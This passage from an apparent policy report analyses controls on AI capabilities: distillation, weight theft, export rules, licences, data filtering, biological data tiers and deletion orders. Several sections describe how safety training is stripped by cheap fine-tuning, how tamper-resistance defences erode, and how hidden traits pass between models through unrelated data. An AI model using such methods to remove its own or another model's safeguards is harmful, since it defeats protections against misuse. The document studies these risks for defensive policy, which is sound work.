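OpenAI concludes that protecting exact traces limits the transfer of capability, even if the traces come from permitted work. The figures for the largest budget support this, but a student can still learn a lot without exact traces. After some reinforcement learning, the student given summaries scored higher on both tests than the student given exact traces had scored before any reinforcement learning.

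### What holds students back

The most basic limit on distillation is the student's own ability. DeepSeek trained six students on the same examples, but on the AIME the student with 1.5 billion weights scored 28.9%, the one with 7 billion 55.5% and the one with 32 billion 72.6%. Size was not the only factor, since a student built on a 70-billion-weight Llama model scored 70%, slightly below the 32-billion-weight student, which was built on Qwen.

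CNAS points out that a distiller can use a teacher's outputs in pre-training as well as in the later stages. In principle, distillation could therefore build up a weak base model too, but this would take far more text and cost more than starting from a strong open-weight model. So distillation from closed models is more of a threat when good open-weight models are available, even if those models are not dangerous themselves.

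In *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025), Busbridge and colleagues at Apple trained teachers and students of many sizes and fitted a formula that predicts a student's error from its size, the amount of text it learns from and the teacher's error. They found that a better teacher can produce a worse student if the student is too weak to imitate it. If the teacher already exists, or if many students will share it, distillation beats ordinary training up to a certain amount of compute, which grows with the size of the student. If a developer has to train the teacher first and wants only one student, training the student directly usually works better.

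This helps explain the third premise of the argument against artifact-based controls, that making a new artifact is much cheaper than making the first. Distillation is cheap largely because someone else has already paid to train the teacher. But Busbridge and colleagues studied pre-training in which the student has access to the teacher's probabilities, so their formula can't predict how many reasoning traces it would take to teach a student to break into a network.

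Lambert also finds that the best teacher is often a smaller, surprising model rather than the strongest one. The leading fully open projects have struggled to update their methods to use the strongest models. A control that covers only the most powerful model could therefore leave distillers free to use the teacher they would have chosen anyway.

The range of questions also limits distillation, because a student learns most about the kinds of question the distiller asks. Lambert reports that writing good questions is now often the hardest part of building these datasets, which contain around a million questions. A company that wants a general rival to Larch needs questions from every field. Someone who wants a single dangerous skill needs far fewer, but Larch would refuse many of the obvious ones.

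OpenAI's experiment suggests that refusals may not be enough. The teacher model did only programming and defensive work, yet the student that saw its exact traces became better at exploiting flaws than the student that saw summaries. It is much less certain that permitted biology questions would teach dangerous laboratory skills in the same way. A program can check within minutes whether an exploit works, which makes it easy to discard bad examples, but checking a laboratory procedure can take a trained biologist weeks.

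Distillation is rarely enough on its own. On SEC-bench Pro, light reinforcement learning added 29 points for OpenAI's student given summaries and 25 points for the one given exact traces. The traces themselves added only 8 points by the end. Lambert calls fine-tuning on a teacher's text "the start of a long, strenuous process" and expects its share of the final performance to keep shrinking as developers do more reinforcement learning.

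Anthropic, by contrast, describes distillation as a way to mimic the most advanced capabilities for a fraction of the development time and cost. These views can be reconciled, because distillation can make the later training much more efficient. This kind of reinforcement learning only works if the model succeeds at least occasionally. A model that succeeds 1.5% of the time needs about 67 attempts on average for each success, while one that succeeds 13.3% of the time needs about 8. Lambert likewise thinks distillation helps most when a developer enters a new field, such as research-level physics, where American companies are far ahead. A developer with plenty of compute could probably manage without distillation, but a smaller one might not.

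### Whether safeguards transfer too

The filter in Larch's product is a separate program, so a student can't acquire it from Larch's answers. Larch's maker has also trained the model itself to refuse harmful requests. A student can learn to refuse too, but only if its training examples include refusals, and a distiller who wants Larch's abilities has good reason to delete those. Anthropic warns on its support site that students can inherit capabilities without the safeguards against uses such as cyberattacks and weapons development. The Frontier Model Forum gives the same warning about students that malicious actors train.

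The developer of a student model can add its own safeguards, but Anthropic complains that companies have released distilled models without safeguards proportionate to the models' capabilities.

Some traits do pass to students without anyone intending it. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud and colleagues (2025) gave a model a preference for owls and had it write lists of numbers that never mentioned animals. They then trained a second copy of the original model on those lists. This copy named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12%. The effect mostly disappeared when the teacher and student came from different base models. The security vendor Penligent similarly concludes from later experiments that the transfer depends heavily on how the two models are related. A student built from Larch's base model might therefore pick up some of Larch's caution, but one built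 on Birch probably wouldn't.

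## Fine-tuning and controls on weights

Someone who holds Larch's weights can fine-tune the model directly and doesn't need to distil it. Companies and governments have tried to control who gets the weights through security against theft, export licences and contract terms. Each defines the controlled object differently, and fine-tuning weakens some much more than others.

### Keeping the file from thieves

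The best-known guide to the problem is *Securing AI Model Weights*, by the American research institute RAND (2024). RAND defines weights as "the learnable parameters that encode the core capabilities of an AI model". After interviewing 32 experts, its researchers defined five security levels by the attackers each should stop. A company at level 3 can probably keep out criminal hackers and dishonest employees. Level 4 should stop most standard operations by leading state hacking groups. Level 5 should stop most of the few operations that the most capable states treat as top priorities.

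At RAND's level 3, staff can use the weights only through software designed to make copying difficult. Level 4 adds hardware that limits how fast data can leave. If Larch's weights took up one terabyte and the connection let out one megabyte a second, copying them would take more than eleven days. Some of RAND's experts thought such limits were extremely useful, while others thought they would be ineffective and would severely disrupt legitimate work. Bandwidth limits would do little to prevent distillation, because a distiller's data leaves as ordinary answers to a customer. Level 3 also limits the number of queries from one account, which affects distillation more directly.

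In 2024 RAND judged that no company could yet reach level 5. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) is a first attempt to turn that level into requirements for data centres. Practice has sometimes been much looser. The speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, said that developers sometimes still kept weights on researchers' laptops, though this would probably become less common.

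RAND noted that several developers had also published policies, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, that match safeguards to a model's capabilities and risks. Under such a policy, a capability triggers the duty to add safeguards, but the company still secures a file of weights. This protection is useful only for closed models, and RAND sees no value in securing particular copies of a model once its developer has published it.

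### The 2025 export rule

A company can also lose control of its weights by legally shipping them abroad. In January 2025, just before President Biden left office, the Bureau of Industry and Security issued what became known as the *AI Diffusion Rule*. It required a licence to export the parameters of closed models trained with 10²⁶ or more operations, and defined parameters as "any value learned during training". Fine-tuning a controlled model would not have exempted it, because the rule expressly covered foreign-made weights that someone had trained further.

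BIS intended to refuse most licences outside a list of close partners such as Japan and Germany. It argued that a terrorist group that obtained the weights even once could permanently use all of the model's capabilities. It also assumed that hostile countries "will not be able to train their own model weights" without thousands of advanced chips.

Distillation weakens that assumption, because distilling a model takes far less computing power than developing the original. The rule put no new restrictions on using a model over the internet, so a foreign company that couldn't import Larch's successor could still have bought its answers. A student model trained on those answers with fewer than 10²⁶ operations would have fallen outside the rule.

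BIS did allow for other developers catching up. It exempted published weights, including versions that users had fine-tuned within a compute limit, and any closed model less powerful than the best open-weight one. BIS reasoned that nobody would have a reason to steal a weaker closed model when a better one was free to download. A closed model could therefore have become exempt, with its weights unchanged, when a stronger open model appeared. The rule was meant to control the most advanced models for as long as they stayed ahead, and BIS said that controlling models behind the frontier would be ineffective.

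Companies had until May 15, 2025 to comply. Two days earlier, the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the rule. A year later GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a legal decision from Congress's watchdog, found that the rule still existed because Commerce had never completed the steps to repeal it. The department removed the entry for weights on November 19, 2026, as part of the new rule on remote access to chips, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Because Commerce never enforced the control on weights, there is no record of whether such a control works. The June 2026 letter about Anthropic's models suggests that the government can still restrict a named model without a general rule.

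### Licences that cover derivatives

The publisher of an open-weight model can't take back the file, but it can attach conditions to using it. For those conditions to still apply after someone fine-tunes the model, the licence has to define what counts as a derivative. Google's 2024 terms of use for its open-weight Gemma models define derivatives broadly, including any model trained on Gemma's outputs to perform similarly. A model distilled from Gemma could therefore be a derivative even if its weights are entirely new.

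Legislators have defined the term more narrowly. According to Pistillo and Villalobos, the definition in California's vetoed SB 1047 covered unmodified copies, copies with changes other than fine-tuning, copies with a limited amount of fine-tuning, and copies combined with other software. It left out models distilled from the original.

These terms mainly affect businesses that have assets and a reputation to lose. Gomes points out that a company deploying a modified model may also be liable for defects under the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, whatever the licence says. A criminal who downloads a model anonymously can ignore both the licence and the directive. To enforce the terms even against a business, the publisher first has to show where the business's model came from, which is harder for a model distilled from the original than for a copy.

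### Three things fine-tuning can do

Fine-tuning takes much less compute than the original training. Pistillo and Villalobos compare three families of fine-tuned models with their originals and find that fine-tuning took less than 10% of the original training compute in every case. They conclude that it can greatly improve performance on narrow tasks. A tenth of Larch's compute would cost about $1.3 million at the prices used earlier, and many useful changes need far less compute.

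What someone gains by paying for fine-tuning depends on what the model could already do. Suppose a model called Larch has the information to answer a dangerous question but refuses. Training it to comply would change its behaviour without adding knowledge. Now suppose Larch tries to break into a practice computer and succeeds once in fifty attempts, because it usually stops too early. Training it to persist would bring out an ability it already had. But if Larch has never encountered a technique, fails however often it tries, and succeeds only after training on new material, the fine-tuning has added a capability.

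The evidence is strongest for fine-tuning that removes refusals. Gomes cites experiments in which Qi and colleagues compromised the safety training of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo with ten examples, for less than $0.20. He also cites the UK AI Security Institute's finding that a few dozen examples can remove safeguards within minutes.

GPT-3.5 Turbo was a closed model that OpenAI let customers fine-tune on its own servers. Qi and colleagues also compromised an open-weight model, Llama-2. A company that fine-tunes a model for customers can inspect their examples, test the result and close an account, but it can do none of this once someone has downloaded the weights. Gomes therefore goes too far in concluding that restricting open weights does not address the underlying weakness. But the experiment does show that keeping weights private is not enough if customers can still fine-tune the model on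 the company's servers.

Researchers usually describe most other fine-tuning as drawing out or adjusting what is already in the model. Pistillo and Villalobos cite two studies of the internal workings of fine-tuned models, which found that training mostly strengthened existing mechanisms or made small additions on top of them. Training on the thousand examples in *s1* may have had this effect too.

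It is harder to prove that fine-tuning has added an ability, because a model can score low beforehand even if it already has the ability. To rule this out, testers would have to remove the model's refusals, give it good tools and let it try many times before fine-tuning it.

Some American policy already treats a model's refusals as removable. In a 2024 report on open weights, NTIA, a Commerce Department agency, used a definition of dangerous models that included any that "could be easily modified to exhibit" certain dangerous skills, even if the released version had safeguards. Applying this definition requires finding out what an easy modification can achieve.

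### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI tested how capable an attacker could make it in biology and cybersecurity. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, fine-tuned the larger version, gpt-oss-120b, to be as capable as possible in both fields. They assumed the attacker had skilled staff and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but could not build a comparable model from scratch. OpenAI did not release the altered models.

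They compared the results with three open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, and with OpenAI's closed model o3. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its "High" risk level. In biology, a model reaches that level if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

On OpenAI's own biology tests, the fine-tuned model beat o3 by one point on one test and scored lower on the rest. On four tests by SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, it performed about as well as o3 on average, and about 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek's model with web browsing. It matched or trailed o3 on every cybersecurity test. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the model had not reached "High" in either field. The findings contributed to the decision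 to release gpt-oss.

The three effects are easy to confuse in the biology scores. On one set of long questions about biological threats, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the fine-tuned model scored above the human experts' baseline of about 20%. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in biology to removing refusals and to using a web browser, which gave the model information it did not have to hold in its weights. Without knowing this, a reader could conclude from the two scores that the training had created an expert. The model still fell short of human experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols, even though Wallace and colleagues had aimed extra training at that task.

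The cybersecurity results isolate the effect of domain training better, because the original model never refused these tasks and browsing hardly helped. Wallace and colleagues trained the model on 264 challenges from hacking competitions. Its score on professional-level challenges rose slightly, but by less than the margin of error. On simulated computer networks, every model scored zero unless it received hints. Distillation, in the form of training on successful attempts by a precursor of o3, brought no improvement. Most failures came from poor time management, mistakes with tools and giving up too soon, rather than from a lack of hacking knowledge.

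The model had some ability, but it was unreliable. Wallace and colleagues estimate that it would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve three quarters of the professional set. Someone searching published code for flaws could make that many attempts, but making them on a live system would probably expose an attacker.

OpenAI's distillation experiment of November 2026 gives a reason not to generalise from the weak result in cybersecurity. Light reinforcement learning sharply raised both student models' scores on SEC-bench Pro. Both had occasionally succeeded before this training, so it may have drawn out an existing ability rather than added a new one. The distinction hardly matters to an attacker who needs reliable results. The experiment used different models and tests, so it doesn't show that Wallace and colleagues missed something in gpt-oss.

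In their 2025 study, Wallace and colleagues did not fine-tune the rival open models, so they probably underestimated what attackers could already do without gpt-oss. But they also used simple tools and fairly small training sets, and did not try further pre-training on the hazardous documents that OpenAI had filtered out, so a more determined attacker might have got further with gpt-oss.

They also warned against judging each release only by how much danger it adds beyond existing models. If each new open model were 3 points more dangerous than the last, every release would look acceptable, but ten of them would add 30 points. They expected that even small open models might eventually reach the "High" level, and suggested developing ways to stop users from training a model for certain tasks.

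### Weights that resist tampering

Researchers had already been working on tamper-resistant training, which is meant to make later attempts to remove a model's safeguards fail, take much longer or damage the model. If it worked, a company could publish Larch's weights and let people adapt them to ordinary work, while the model's refusals stayed in place.

Developers have often reported that these defences survive thousands or tens of thousands of training steps, each a small adjustment to the weights. *TamperBench* (2026) cites outside testers who found that the best defences lasted only several hundred steps. The gap probably arises because teams tend to test their own defences against attacks they have already thought of. *TamperBench* provides a common set of tests, covering 21 open-weight models and nine kinds of tampering, so that such claims can be compared. It measures how well safeguards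 survive, whereas OpenAI's study measured how dangerous a model can become.

Later work on defences against malicious fine-tuning has not been encouraging. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) finds them vulnerable to simple attacks, and *A Few Steps Further* (2026) examines why they erode as training continues.

The defender is at a disadvantage because it cannot change the weights after releasing them. Attackers can study the defence for as long as they like and try again whenever a method fails, without anyone noticing.

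A defence that withstands several hundred fine-tuning steps might stop an amateur working alone, but one skilled person can remove the safeguards and publish the modified model for everyone else. Wallace and colleagues note that "uncensored" versions of many open models are already public. Tamper resistance would therefore have to hold against the most capable person willing to share a modified copy, not just the typical criminal.

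### What a thief gets that a distiller doesn't

There is still reason to guard closed weights. RAND's main argument is that a stolen model is useful almost immediately, whereas reproducing it requires the data, methods and computing power that went into it. RAND cites a reported training cost of $78 million for GPT-4, and an estimated cost of less than half a cent to generate a thousand tokens with such a model. A thief would pay only for the break-in and for running the model.

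Distillation makes this comparison less one-sided than it was in 2024, since a distiller can benefit from the original developer's spending without stealing the weights. But distillation reproduces the model's abilities only in part. In Anthropic's test, which covered only software problems, the students trailed their teacher even with full reasoning traces. A thief gets the model's abilities in every field, including those that nobody thought to ask about. The original developer can also interrupt a distiller by closing its accounts, but it can't switch off a stolen copy.

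Theft also makes re-derivation easier. Someone who holds Larch's weights can read its full reasoning and its probabilities for every word, with no account limits, and can remove its refusals before asking the questions. That would make the stolen copy a much better teacher than the paid service. Protecting the weights therefore helps keep distillation slow and incomplete, though it can't prevent it.

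A stolen model becomes outdated, and its weights do not explain how to build the next one. For that, a rival needs algorithmic insights, the techniques and know-how that improve AI systems. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) identifies 44 ways for an attacker to obtain them. A company can store its weights in a few guarded places, but an insight may be spread across code, documents and employees' memories, and some can be passed on in a brief conversation. The paper recommends dividing the knowledge so that few people hold a complete insight. Protection at the highest levels could mean isolated buildings and restrictions on employees' travel, which would make ordinary research much harder.

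The value of weight security also depends on the attacker. A criminal group has little chance of training an advanced model itself, so theft might be its only way to get one, and RAND's level 3 is designed to stop such groups. A powerful state could also use distillation or its own research, so stealing the weights would mainly save it time, but reliable protection against its best hackers was not available when RAND wrote. Either attacker can also download an open-weight model and fine-tune it, so theft adds only the capabilities that the best open model lacks.

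## Synthetic data and controls on datasets

Fine-tuning an open-weight model to do something new requires data as well as weights, so controls can also target the data. Developers filter dangerous material out of their models' training data. Some scientists want to restrict access to sensitive biological datasets. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has made companies delete unlawfully obtained data and the models trained on it. All of these controls are weaker if someone can replace the missing data, and a model trained on the original data can sometimes generate a replacement.

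### Filtering text before pretraining

Most leading laboratories do some basic filtering of their training data, according to *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026). In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues noted that the developers who had mentioned filtering did not say precisely what they removed or how they judged the result. O'Brien's team trained models from scratch, with and without a filter, and published them for others to test.

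Each model had 6.9 billion weights and was trained on 550 billion tokens. To build the filter, O'Brien and colleagues had a language model list key terms from 24,453 documents on biology relevant to weapons. The strict filter removed any document that contained at least two of the terms, which came to 8.42% of the documents in the main stage of training and 9.36% in a shorter final stage. A milder version used a small classifier to keep harmless documents that the strict filter would have removed from the final stage, and removed 4.96% of the documents in that stage. Running the filter took less than 1% of the computing used for training. Rathi and Radford favour filtering individual tokens, because unwanted passages often appear in otherwise useful documents.

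O'Brien and colleagues tested the models on WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions about biology that is related to weapons but fairly harmless in itself. Always picking the longest answer scores 46% on the original test, compared with 25% for random guessing. They therefore used 868 questions that other models could not guess from the options alone, and a separate format that does not show the model the options. In that format, the filtered models scored about as well as chance. Filtering did not measurably reduce their general knowledge or reasoning.

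The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models on the 24,453 documents. The filtering withstood up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens of this training, whereas safeguards added after pretraining usually fail within several hundred steps. Fine-tuning the filtered models on ordinary Wikipedia articles did not restore the knowledge, but the same training quickly undid circuit breaking, an alternative safeguard that scrambles a finished model's internal processing of dangerous topics.

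In absolute terms, 10,000 steps is not many. O'Brien and colleagues concede that an attacker who can run a hundred steps can run a few thousand more at little extra cost. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, put the chip time for one such attack at about $50, assuming that the attacker already has suitable data. Getting that data may be the real obstacle. The WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make, and O'Brien and colleagues expect that a truly hazardous dataset would require rarer expertise. Researchers have also at least partly restored excluded knowledge in models trained on genome sequences.

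Developers may be able to make filtering harder to undo. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, alternated ordinary training on filtered text with steps that made the model worse at predicting the unwanted text. They used medical knowledge as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. For a model with one billion weights, an attacker needed over 20 times as many tokens of medical text to undo this training as to undo filtering alone. If the same ratio held for the models in *Deep Ignorance*, the computing would still cost only about $1,000, but the attacker would need some six billion tokens of relevant text, or many passes over a smaller collection.

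### Supplying the facts in the prompt

An attacker may be able to supply the missing knowledge in the prompt instead of putting it back into the weights. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers, with help from Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and asked each question with and without the abstract in the prompt. The filtered models did well when they had the abstract, so filtering had removed the facts but not the ability to read a passage and use it.

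Circuit breaking helped here because it made the models bad at using dangerous passages, even when those passages contained the answer. Combining it with filtering gave the best protection against most of the attacks. But no combination withstood an attack that fine-tuned the model and then supplied the abstract with the questions.

O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can find the right passage could read it themselves, so the model may add little. This argument works well for a single fact but is less reassuring for someone who needs help combining fifty papers, which the paper's questions did not test.

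For a closed model, the same weakness could be useful. A company could filter dangerous knowledge out of the weights, keep it in a separate database and connect the database only for trusted users. *BioTIER* (2026) recommends a similar division, in which developers would remove some biological content from pretraining altogether and verified scientists under institutional oversight could ask about other restricted topics. Related fields already verify users by their institution, but nobody has systematically set this up for AI and biosecurity.

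Filtering also seems to work better on knowledge than on behaviour. Models trained without toxic text did not consistently resist attacks better than models trained with it. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that producing abuse doesn't require precise knowledge, whereas a scientific fact may appear in only a small share of the training documents.

### Writing a replacement dataset

Suppose publishers withdrew every chemistry textbook from AI training after the model Larch had learned from them. A rival could ask Larch for explanations, worked problems and exam questions, varying the topic and difficulty to avoid repetition. It would remove duplicates and wrong answers, checking the answers with a program where possible and otherwise with a chemist or another model. It would then train its own model on the rest, without using the textbooks themselves. Few of the original sentences would reappear,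 so a search for copied passages would find little.

Developers already do this on a large scale with unrestricted material. Microsoft trained its small model phi-4 partly on text generated by OpenAI's stronger GPT-4o. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, estimates that generating this text took about 25% as much compute as phi-4's pretraining budget, and calls this a relatively extreme case. If Larch's maker devoted the same share of its 1.9 × 10²⁵ operations to generating data, it would use about 4.8 × 10²⁴ operations, which would cost roughly $3.3 million at the prices used earlier. This estimate excludes the cost of training the teacher model. Laws differ on whether operations used to generate data count towards a threshold.

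A narrow dataset costs far less. The documents in *Deep Ignorance* contain about 150 million tokens. At the price RAND cited in 2024, under half a cent per thousand tokens, generating that much text would cost less than $800. The buyer would still need a model that knows the material and will write it out. The estimate also excludes checking the text, which may require the same experts whose work made the original expensive.

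O'Brien and colleagues asked Claude to rewrite their documents with false information, hoping that training on falsehoods would make a model harder to attack. Training on the false documents often raised the filtered models' test scores instead. The researchers suspect that text resembling biology writing helped the models exploit clues in the questions. Someone who generated a replacement dataset and checked only the test score could therefore believe the dataset had worked when it had taught the model nothing true.

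A synthetic replacement for a dataset can also lack whatever knowledge its source model lacks. Rathi and Radford cite an experiment in which researchers suppressed unwanted knowledge in a teacher model, then distilled that model into a student trained from scratch. The student performed like a model trained only on harmless data. So synthetic data passes on a capability only when the model that generates it still has that capability.

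### Traits that pass through unrelated data

People who filter generated data usually check its content. The owl experiment by Cloud and colleagues, described earlier, gives reason to doubt that this is enough, because the teacher's preference for owls passed to the student through lists of numbers. Their mathematical explanation depends on the teacher and the student starting from the same weights. Under certain conditions, a training step that brings the student's outputs closer to the teacher's also moves the student's weights in the direction the teacher's had moved, even if the outputs have nothing to do with owls.

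The same process can transfer a simple skill. In *Covert Trait Propagation Is Representation Alignment*, Chauhan and Shah (2026) trained a small network on pure noise, using the outputs of a teacher that could recognise handwritten digits. The student also learned to recognise digits, provided it started from the same weights as the teacher. OpenAI's cybersecurity experiment of November 2026 suggests that harmless-looking outputs can also transfer hazardous skills.

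Cloud and colleagues' results suggested that transfer required a shared base model, but later experiments make this look more like a condition for a strong effect. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) varied the starting weights, training data, data order, size and design of small language models, and found some transfer in every case. When the teacher and student came from the same model, the student's preference rose above that of every untreated comparison model in 97% of runs, with a median gain of 35 percentage points in those runs. When they differed in both starting weights and data order, this happened in 19% of runs and the median gain was 0.8 points. *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* (2026) describes another route, which depends on how models represent words and transferred the trait just as well to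 students from a different base.

Reading the data more carefully might not help. Tang and colleagues built new lists that matched the teacher's only in how often each number appeared. These lists kept 40% to 92% of the original effect in one family of models and 5% to 36% in another, though no single line in them is suspicious. Testing the student for the teacher's trait can also miss something, because *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) finds that a student sometimes picks up a related trait more strongly than the teacher's own.

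These findings matter more to a developer trying to keep a trait out of a model than to an attacker trying to rebuild a dataset, because a preference for owls or an ability to recognise ten digits is much simpler than a body of scientific knowledge. If a company filters its pretraining data but later trains on text from an unfiltered version of the same model, it can't rely on inspecting that text to keep the trait out.

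### What a model cannot regenerate

Larch can write thousands of questions about the boiling point of water and answer them correctly, because the answer appears often in its training data. If a chemist measures the boiling point of a new compound, Larch can only estimate the result from similar compounds. Generating a thousand estimates doesn't help much, since they all come from the same incomplete knowledge.

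Information theory puts this exactly. Let X be a set of laboratory results, M a model and S the synthetic data someone generates from the model without looking at X again. The data processing inequality then gives

I(X; S) ≤ I(X; M)

where I measures how much knowing one thing reveals about another. Synthetic data can't reveal more about the results than the model already contains. If M learned from X, that may be a great deal. If M never saw X, it contains only what related data implies.

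The limit applies only when the generated data isn't checked against the outside world. Such a check adds information, so developers can generate mathematics problems and software that go beyond what the teacher model could reliably do. For many biological questions, the only reliable check is to pay for and run the experiment.

Dataset controls are weakest for text that an accessible model has already learned and strongest for new measurements. Filtering public textbooks out of one model's training data keeps their content out of that model, but anyone with an unfiltered model can generate substitutes, and libraries still hold the originals. Withholding the only copy of a new set of measurements forces a rival to repeat the laboratory work or settle for predictions.

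This distinction is less certain for predictions. Computer models already predict the shapes of proteins from their sequences, and scientists use the predictions as data. Restricted measurements can also lose their protection later if someone releases a model trained on them, because other people can use the model to generate data. A restriction on the data therefore has to cover the trained model too.

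### Tiers for new biological data

*Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) proposes rules that fit this distinction fairly well. The rules have five Biosecurity Data Levels and would restrict only newly created data about pathogens, leaving the vast majority of biological data open. More than 100 researchers endorsed data controls in general at the 50th anniversary of the Asilomar Conference, the 1975 meeting at which scientists agreed on precautions for genetic engineering.

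| Level | What a model could learn from the data | Who could use it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Anything not listed below | Anyone |
| 1 | General patterns in viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms | Users with managed, logged access |
| 2 | Traits of viruses that could cause pandemics in animals | Users with accredited identities |
| 3 | Traits of viruses likely to infect humans | Users with approval for a stated use |
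| 4 | Traits of enhanced variants of possible pandemic viruses | Users who pass screening beforehand |

At the two highest levels, scientists would work in a trusted research environment. They would send their code to a secure computer that holds the data, and only checked results could leave. England's OpenSAFELY already handles health records this way, though not for large AI training runs. The environment would also stop scientists from exporting the weights of models trained on the most hazardous data. Level 1 includes model-predicted protein structures, so the proposal already treats some synthetic data as sensitive.

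The main argument for the tiers is that biological data is hard to produce. Bloomfield and colleagues argue that producing it still takes money and expertise, while computing and code are now widely accessible. A National Academies report on AI in the life sciences found that good biological datasets are scarce outside a few areas such as protein sequences and structures, according to *Importance of Data in AI-Enabled Biological Models* (2026). NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, also wants managed access to the very large datasets that laboratories will produce in the coming years. It considers how broad these controls should be an open question, because nobody yet knows whether restricting only data on human pathogens would be enough.

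That depends on how well models generalise. Bloomfield and colleagues assume that a model needs data closely related to the dangerous skill, particularly measurements of what a virus does along with its sequence. They acknowledge that some models already predict how well a virus will fare from sequences alone, and say that their tiers would need revision if models could generalise far enough from such data. Early evidence supports their assumption. Maiwald and colleagues found that their models relied on data from a viral family to become proficient with that family, and did not readily gain this proficiency from data on other families. However, they studied only one model design, and larger or different models might generalise better.

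Restrictions could also slow useful research. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026) suggests the tiers might have covered much of the early data on how the virus entered cells and evaded antibodies. Bloomfield and colleagues would lift the restrictions for any pathogen causing a significant, ongoing outbreak. This answers the objection for most of a pandemic, but in the first weeks, when scientists are still arguing about whether the outbreak is significant, access to the data would depend on how quickly officials acted.

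The tiers would also require new institutions. Bloomfield and colleagues want Congress to create an independent board that sets clear rules for all scientists, including those without government funding, and to pay for secure computing so that small laboratories can comply. Other countries would have to adopt similar rules, because a single open copy abroad would defeat the restriction. Meanwhile, the White House's Genesis Mission aims to train AI systems on massive scientific datasets, according to Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026). The two efforts are compatible, but access would have to be decided before the training.

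### Orders to delete data and models

Deletion orders come after a model has been trained on the data. According to the law firm Mintz (2024), the FTC first used one in 2019 against Cambridge Analytica, which had harvested Facebook users' data. The company had to delete any algorithms that "originated, in whole or in part, from" the data. In 2021 the FTC settled with Everalbum, a photo app that had used customers' pictures to develop facial recognition. The order gave the company 90 days to delete any models or algorithms "developed in whole or in part using" the customers' biometric information.

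Such orders were common under Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC during the Biden administration. Hughes and Whitford (2026) report in *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies* that the agency may be losing interest in them. In March 2026 Commissioner Mark Meador called deletion one of "the more extreme measures", though he did not rule it out. The same day, the FTC announced a settlement with the dating site OkCupid that required no deletion.

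OkCupid gave user photos to the AI company Clarifai in 2014. In April 2026, Clarifai said it had deleted 3 million photos and the models trained on them, according to Reuters' *AI company deleted OKCupid user photos, data after FTC scrutiny* (2026). The FTC did not accuse Clarifai of wrongdoing. Clarifai did not say how many models it had deleted or how long it had used them. It had obtained the photos almost twelve years earlier, which left ample time to train a model on them and then train successors on that model's outputs.

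Suppose a company uses a model trained on unlawful photos to generate artificial faces, trains a second model on those faces, and then deletes the photos and the first model. The Cambridge Analytica wording could plausibly cover the second model, which originated in part from the photos. Under the Everalbum wording, the company could argue that it never used the photos to develop the second model. Either order would bind only the company it names, so a customer who had trained a separate model on the artificial faces could keep that model.

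However, re-derivation doesn't always defeat a deletion order, because the FTC isn't trying to eliminate facial recognition. If Everalbum had bought properly licensed photos and built an equally good model from them, it would have lost the benefit of its deception without any loss to the public. Re-derivation defeats the order when the replacement preserves the benefit of the unlawful data, as the artificial faces would.

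In *The Deletion Remedy*, Wilf-Townsend (2025) argues that model deletion has a serious flaw as a remedy even without synthetic data. According to a review on Jotwell, a site that reviews legal scholarship, the flaw is that courts and regulators can order a company to delete a model without showing that the unlawful data accounts for its value. For a large language model, that data might be a tiny share of the total. Wilf-Townsend would have courts first assess how much of the model's value came from the unlawful data. The reviewer worries that disputes over valuation would undo much of the remedy's benefit. If a second model were trained on the first model's output, a court would have to estimate how much of the first model's value came from the unlawful data, and then how much of that value reached the second.

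## Compute thresholds and what they count

Compute thresholds raise a similar accounting problem when a student model learns from a teacher's outputs, because a regulator has to decide how much of the compute used on the teacher counts toward the student's total. In the example below, the student's total is 3.7 × 10²³ operations on one count and nearly a hundred times as many on another.

### The thresholds in late 2026

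The EU uses two thresholds. The lower one helps decide which models are general-purpose, and is set in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), not in the AI Act itself. The Commission normally treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can produce text or speech, or turn text into images or video. Developers typically use about that much compute to train a model with a billion weights on a lot of data. A model that can only transcribe speech does not qualify even if its training took 10²⁴ operations, while an unusually versatile model can qualify with less than 10²³. Providers of general-purpose models generally have to document them, follow a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

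The higher threshold, 10²⁵, is in the Act, which presumes that a model trained with more compute than this has "high-impact capabilities", meaning they match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will exceed the threshold, which can be before training starts. The provider can argue that the model is weaker than its compute suggests, but promising safeguards won't change the model's classification. The Commission bases its enforcement on its guidelines, but they don't bind providers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

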